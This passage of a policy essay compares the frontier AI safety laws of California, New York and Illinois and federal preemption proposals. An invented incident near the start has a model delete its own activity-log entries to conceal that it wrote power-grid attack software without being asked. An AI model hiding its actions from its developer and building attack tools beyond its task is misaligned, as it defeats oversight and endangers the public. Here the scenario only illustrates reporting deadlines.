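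The audit could also help other states. A large developer will probably use one framework nationwide, and all three laws penalize a company that doesn't follow its own framework. If an Illinois auditor reported that a company had violated its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could read the published finding and bring their own cases.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $5 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. At 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027, the security team finds that the model has been deleting entries from its activity log. The missing entries cover two weeks in which the model, without being asked, wrote software for attacking power grids. Nobody has been hurt, but on Wednesday 10 March managers formally decide that this was a critical safety incident.

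All three laws probably cover it, because the model deceived its developer outside a test, in a way that suggests a greater risk of catastrophe. But the company must tell different people at different times:

- **Illinois:** the emergency agency and the attorney general, by 9 a.m. on Sunday 7 March, since the facts already supported a reasonable belief on Thursday.
- **New York:** the office in the Department of Financial Services, also by Sunday morning. The company might argue for Saturday 13 March, because the RAISE Act also allows 72 hours from a formal determination.
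- **California:** Cal OES, by 19 March if discovery happened on the Thursday, or by 25 March if it happened when managers made their decision.

Officials in Illinois could therefore learn about the incident 18 days before officials in the company's home state. The Illinois attorney general would learn about it at the same time as the emergency agency, while in New York the office only has to consider telling the attorney general.

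New York officials might not be told at all. The RAISE Act wouldn't apply to a model that ran on servers in Texas and was used only by people working in California. It probably would apply if even one engineer used the model from a New York office.

If the company told none of them, the maximum fines for a first violation would total $3 million. If it already had violations in New York and Illinois, the maximum would be $7 million, or about 12 hours of its revenue.

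If a model breaks into another company's network and steals data but doesn't tamper with its logs, the developer probably doesn't have to report it in California, New York or Illinois unless someone is injured or the damage is enormous. New York and Illinois copied this gap from California's law, where, on Cal OES's reading, it excluded the attack on Hugging Face. They had little chance to learn from that attack, which began just days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. New York's office may be able to require reports of such break-ins by regulation, but a developer could object that only the legislature can change the law's definition.

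### What a state can copy and what it must build

The published documents are the easiest part of California's approach for other states to copy. People in any state can read a framework on a company's website at no extra cost to the company, and a framework detailed enough for New York will generally satisfy California and Illinois. Transparency reports must contain the same information in all three states. Illinois also asks for the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare companies everywhere.

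Confidential summaries of internal-use risks are only slightly harder to manage. A developer on the normal schedule would send four a year to each of three offices, or 12 in total. With 20 states, it would send 80, but most would be copies of the same text.

Copying a statute doesn't give a state the expertise to handle the information it receives. Each office needs people who can recognize a dangerous incident from a short description and ask the company the right questions. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the salaries, but that doesn't increase the number of specialists willing to leave an AI company for a state emergency agency. If an office receives only two or three serious reports a year, its specialists will get little practice.

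Illinois's law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't create a body to certify them. California is creating one, though it doesn't require anyone to hire the auditors it certifies. California's certification criteria are due in May 2027, eight months before the Illinois audits begin, so a developer could use California's certification as evidence that its Illinois auditor is competent.

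### Experiments and duplicated work

CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" and notes that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones became law. This pattern shows what legislators will accept, but not which rules make AI safer. The comparison ended in June 2026, when emergency shutdown requirements seemed to have lost support, but California's advisers recommended them again in November.

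The same few companies are subject to all three laws, so there is no comparison group for measuring the effect of each one. If developers' frameworks improve in 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was the Illinois audit, New York's requirement for detail or competition between the companies.

It will be easier to compare the offices. Three agencies may receive the same incident report, and one may recognize a danger that the others overlook. If each caught 90% of serious incidents and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one incident in a thousand:

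0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The real benefit would be much smaller because all three offices would read the same description from the company, with the same facts missing. Each would also spend time on its own false alarms. Another office would be useful if it asked different questions, but would add very little by reading the same four-item form.

Conflicting definitions are mostly a future problem, but state laws already differ in how they treat an open-weight model that crosses the compute threshold only because a second company trains it further. New York copied California's wording, under which such a model may have no frontier developer. Illinois's law covers anyone who trains a frontier model using enough computing power, so a court there might find it easier to treat the second company as a frontier developer.

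The three states' laws may differ more if California acts on its own advice. A wider incident definition and a 48-hour deadline would be clear improvements, but New York and Illinois would then no longer match California on these points. California shouldn't delay for that reason. The New York and Illinois offices must recommend updates in their yearly reports, but the first of these aren't due until 2028 and 2029, so legislators in those states would do better to follow California's debate directly.

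### Whether disclosure is the right thing to copy

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument is close to the Carnegie report's, though the institute generally favors free markets. Bailey's position and the unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggest that disclosure can win support from people who would oppose stricter regulation.

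A state that legislates in 2027 will know more than California did in 2025. It can study the Hugging Face attack and outside reviews that found serious weaknesses in a leading company's evidence. It therefore has less reason to begin with the same rules as California, and could immediately adopt a wider definition of an incident and compulsory checks of company records.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) argues that frontier developers shouldn't have to manage risk alone, and that managing it in the industries that use AI is just as important. This approach suits states, which already regulate hospitals, insurers and utilities. A health department doesn't need an expert on frontier models to require a hospital to plan for an AI failure. However, sector rules can't replace incident reports from developers,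 because a hospital inspector would never learn that a model was deleting logs inside a lab.

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is concerned with making AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. The three state laws only partly address that concern because they all let developers choose their own precautions. Even the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises.

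### Sharing the work

The states could start with a common incident form. All three laws require the same four items, so the agencies could probably agree on one form without new legislation and add questions about urgency, which the four items don't cover.

Sharing completed reports is harder. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include Cal OES. California and Illinois may send incident reports to their own officials and the federal government, but their laws don't list other states as recipients. New York could therefore share information with California more easily than the reverse. A short amendment in each state could fix this, and should also make clear that shared reports stay confidential.

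Legislators could go further and let a filing in one state count in all three. Each state can accept a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own, but none of the laws extends this to another state's rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes comparable audits, a test that the California and New York laws would both fail. It would be simpler to recognize incident reports separately, so that a report filed in one state within 72 hours met the deadline in all three.

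Recognizing another state's audit would save more money, but developers might look for the state with the most lenient auditors. To guard against this, California could accept Illinois audits only from organizations it had certified. It could also accept only an audit's factual findings, such as when a company tested a model, and decide for itself whether the company had broken California law.

Insurance regulators have shared work like this for decades. The state where an insurer is based examines its finances, and other states generally rely on that examination if a national association has accredited the first state's regulator. New York's new AI office is in the department that supervises insurers, so its staff will have colleagues who know the system well. Under a similar arrangement for AI, California would examine many of the leading developers, and other states would depend on it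 to hire enough qualified examiners.

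## What a federal version would keep or change

Singer and colleagues suggest that California's experience can give federal policymakers "real-world evidence". After eleven months there isn't much of it, because Cal OES won't publish its first yearly report until 2027. The most useful lesson so far comes from the state's conclusion that the attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable incident, which exposed a gap in SB 53's definition. A federal bill that copied the definition would have the same gap, and Congress would probably take longer than California to close it.

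### When California accepts a federal rule instead

SB 53 already lets federal rules replace one part of the state's law, its incident-reporting rules. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as the substitute. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. They don't have to require reports to California.

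A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule declares this to Cal OES. Complying with that rule then counts as complying with SB 53's incident section, and breaking it violates SB 53. Suppose Cal OES designated a federal rule that required reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer that opted in and reported on the tenth day would violate California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days. California's Attorney General could then seek a fine, regardless of what federal officials did. Because the provision also covers guidance, a developer could make a voluntary federal standard binding on itself by opting in.

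The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer that opts in must still give California its framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Cal OES doesn't have to designate a federal rule, and it must withdraw a designation if the rule no longer meets the conditions. It might also stop receiving reports from companies that opted in, which would leave gaps in its yearly report. Before designating a rule, it should therefore get a federal promise to share reports. There is no obvious candidate at present, since Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents.

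Cal OES can turn down a federal rule that is weaker than the state's, but California has no such choice under preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can override the state's rule and replace it with a weaker one or none at all.

### Washington in December 2026

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025, as CSIS recounts. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt "cumbersome" state laws.

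The administration then became more worried about the models themselves. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House considered reviewing such models before release, but its June order made participation voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

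Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Effect on state laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Transparency for frontier models, with further titles on workforce, cybersecurity and research | Three-year preemption of laws that specifically regulate model development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Public safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports to the Commerce Department | Permanent preemption, intended to cover catastrophic risk only | In committee |
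| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks; federal power to block a release | Would override state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | A minimum that states may exceed | Outline |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft of the first bill within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws for three years. Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising its Commerce Department provisions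 into the FRONTIER Act, which has narrower preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The Senate draft came from talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

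All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a federal law will almost certainly need Republican votes.

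The law firm WilmerHale also expects more congressional oversight. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) it advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". This is sensible legal advice, but it is a problem for any law that relies on developers to promise more than the minimum.

According to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026), Newsom presented his November proposals as a national model while preparing for a likely presidential run. The proposals are quite different from SB 53. They include state-set standards, compulsory testing and shutdown orders, none of which California has tried. They may be a good plan, but they can't yet provide the real-world evidence that Singer and colleagues have in mind.

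### What changes when the regulator is national

The FRONTIER Act would fix one weakness in SB 53's thresholds by tying coverage to what a developer spends on AI. The bill defines this spending to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for the costs (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026, as posted by Trahan's office). A well-funded lab with few sales could therefore be in the upper tier.

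**Foreign developers.** The definition also counts spending in "foreign commerce", so a lab couldn't avoid it by training its models abroad. Federal courts can sometimes hear a federal claim against a foreign company that has enough ties to the United States as a whole but not to any one state. The federal government, unlike California, also controls exports and imports. According to CSIS, it used export controls in June 2026 to block people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But a federal fine would have little effect on a Chinese lab that had no American assets and had already put its model's weights online.

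Federal testers could use classified information to examine dangers that California's testers can't. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester may have to compare its answers with classified material. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government isn't yet set up to do this easily. CAISI's staff would need security clearances and secure computers, and agencies would need ways to send them classified data.

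If a classified test went badly, the company might be unable to publish the result, and the public could learn only that the government had reviewed the model. Congress could require CAISI to publish its overall conclusion and give the evidence to committees with cleared staff. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a separate House bill, would protect classified details while letting agencies share reports with the intelligence community, according to Rep. Moran's office. It would also require developers to update their reports as they learned more, which SB 53 leaves optional.

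**Enforcement.** Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A single office would see incidents from the whole country, so it would get more practice than any state office. But if it were also the only enforcer, a company could break the law without penalty whenever the administration lost interest. According to Johnson, Republicans are already complaining that the federal government isn't enforcing existing laws. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law too, as it did with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

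Broad preemption could also weaken older state laws. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. If Congress overrode all state rules on catastrophic AI risk, defendants in similar cases would surely argue that the override covered those laws too.

California's legislature can revise SB 53 every year, but Congress might not return to a subject for a decade. A federal law therefore needs an agency that can update its details. Khan points out that an agency changing binding rules must normally consult the public and give reasons, which takes time but makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private. An agency could also weaken the rules, for instance by raising a threshold until no company met it. The safest design would let the agency extend coverage but not reduce it below a minimum set by Congress.

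### Tests with and without the power to block

Khan's paper comments on each provision of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the elements common to the California, New York and Illinois laws, give CAISI a larger role and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism".

Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. CAISI could recommend precautions but couldn't stop a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

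Khan argues that this makes a mandatory test almost advisory. Publication would put some pressure on companies, since few would want to explain to a jury why they ignored a government warning. But a lawsuit after a biological attack can't undo the attack. The rule would also become weaker as CAISI's workload grew.

Here is an invented case. CAISI has two teams, each test takes one team six weeks, and the deadline is 60 days. The teams can complete about 17 tests a year, which seems enough for five developers that release three models each. But developers often release models at about the same time to keep up with one another. If all five submit a model on the same day, the results arrive like this:

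- day 42: two models
- day 84: two more
- day 126: the last one

Three of the five companies could release their models untested after day 60, although CAISI had enough capacity for the year. With a 30-day extension, only one could. Khan suggests either a time-limited extension or enough funding to match the workload. The extension seems clearly better than automatic permission, because a missed danger could harm everyone else much more than a month's delay would harm a company.

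More money alone might not solve the problem. Khan estimates that the House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks specialists and secure computing facilities would be hardest to get. CAISI would have to hire many of its specialists from the labs it tests, and some would want to go back. The blueprint proposes fast hiring but doesn't mention rules on conflicts of interest.

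Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have private firms do the yearly audits and periodic technical assessments. Private assessors are useful when the government has too many cases to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government staff could start sooner, and the companies wouldn't be paying them. The Senate negotiators were also divided over who should run the tests, according to Stan.

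Anthropic made a different proposal eight days after OpenAI, which Khan describes as a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would give the tests force, but it would also make mistakes more serious, and METR's reviews show how hard it is to judge a model's overall risk. A power to block should therefore depend on specific failures, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, rather than on an official's general impression that a model is unsafe.

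Undefined terms could weaken a federal law as much as a shortage of testers. OpenAI's blueprint uses "severe risk" in several provisions, including its whistleblower protections, without defining it. An employee who reported that a model could write ransomware might not know whether the law protected her until a court decided. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

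SB 53's definitions are narrow, but they give figures for deaths and damage, which is one good reason to start from its text. The blueprint's incident duty refers to "deployed models", so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

### Is SB 53 good enough to copy?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, argued against copying SB 53 at the federal level in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI called the law a good first step for California, but quoted Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". ARI objected that nobody systematically verifies compliance, that developers' precautions don't have to meet any standard, that the law is hard to update, and that officials have no emergency powers. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that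 it finds in a model it has already released.

The 2026 state laws partly address the objection about verification. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is setting up voluntary certification for auditors. A federal bill that copied only SB 53 would include neither.

Nobody has answered the objection about standards. ARI's example of a better law was the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act lets developers choose their own precautions, so on this point the state laws have moved further from what ARI wanted.

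New York's new office can add reporting requirements, which partly answers the complaint about updating the law. That complaint is stronger against a federal law. ARI concedes that California can probably amend SB 53 when it needs to, because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but says a federal law could take years to change even when everyone agrees.

Several federal proposals would give officials emergency powers over a dangerous model, which none of the three state laws does. One bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act also has a mechanism for halting deployment, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, but it lets the developer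 make the initial decision to release a risky model.

ARI's case against copying SB 53 unchanged is therefore still strong. A federal law should at least add the Illinois audit and give an agency power to update the definitions. Pressure for more comes from senators as well as campaigners. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

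### One national standard or a federal minimum

Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Bloomberg Government, that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines." They are right about the risks, and one standard would have practical advantages. A developer would report an incident once, to one office, by one deadline. The few people qualified to assess frontier models could work together. Voters in Ohio, who have no say in California's laws, would also get a say in rules that affect the models they use.

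Only three states have frontier safety laws, their definitions are nearly identical, and the heaviest duties apply to companies that can easily afford lawyers. For now, this weakens the usual complaint about a "fifty-state patchwork", which Representative Scott Peters repeated in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

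A single federal standard can also leave no binding requirement in place. The June draft would have preempted part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It would instead have asked a federal agency to develop voluntary standards. The draft would also have ended California's requirement that AI developers of any size publish summaries of their training data.

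Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, also wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies called for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

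Recent history supports a federal minimum that states can exceed. If Congress had copied SB 53 in late 2025 and barred the states from going further, Illinois couldn't have required audits, and California couldn't now widen its definition of an incident. A minimum also works well for most of the duties in these laws, because a developer that meets a stricter rule, such as a 48-hour deadline, also meets a looser one, such as a 72-hour deadline.

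State enforcement works less well for shutdowns. If California ordered a company to turn off a model, the order might also cut off a hospital in Texas, where state officials had no part in the decision. Congress would have good reason to let only the federal government order nationwide shutdowns, while giving states the right to request them.

If Congress preempts state laws, the timing will matter as much as the scope. ARI says the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the private audit market it relies on would take years to set up. Suppose the bill became law in July 2027 and federal audits began in July 2030. Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would probably never happen, and the largest developers would go two and a half years without the audits that state law would have required. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI says that preemption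 should come with a federal framework "in place", but Congress could enact a framework long before anyone can run the tests.

SB 53's rule on federal incident reporting suggests a better order, because Cal OES can accept a federal substitute only once it exists and is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could apply the same test to each duty, keeping state audits until federal audits were running and state incident reports until a federal office was ready to receive them. A neutral body would have to decide when each federal replacement was ready, because an administration that opposed state laws might declare it ready too early and the states might never agree that it was. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, would be a reasonable choice.
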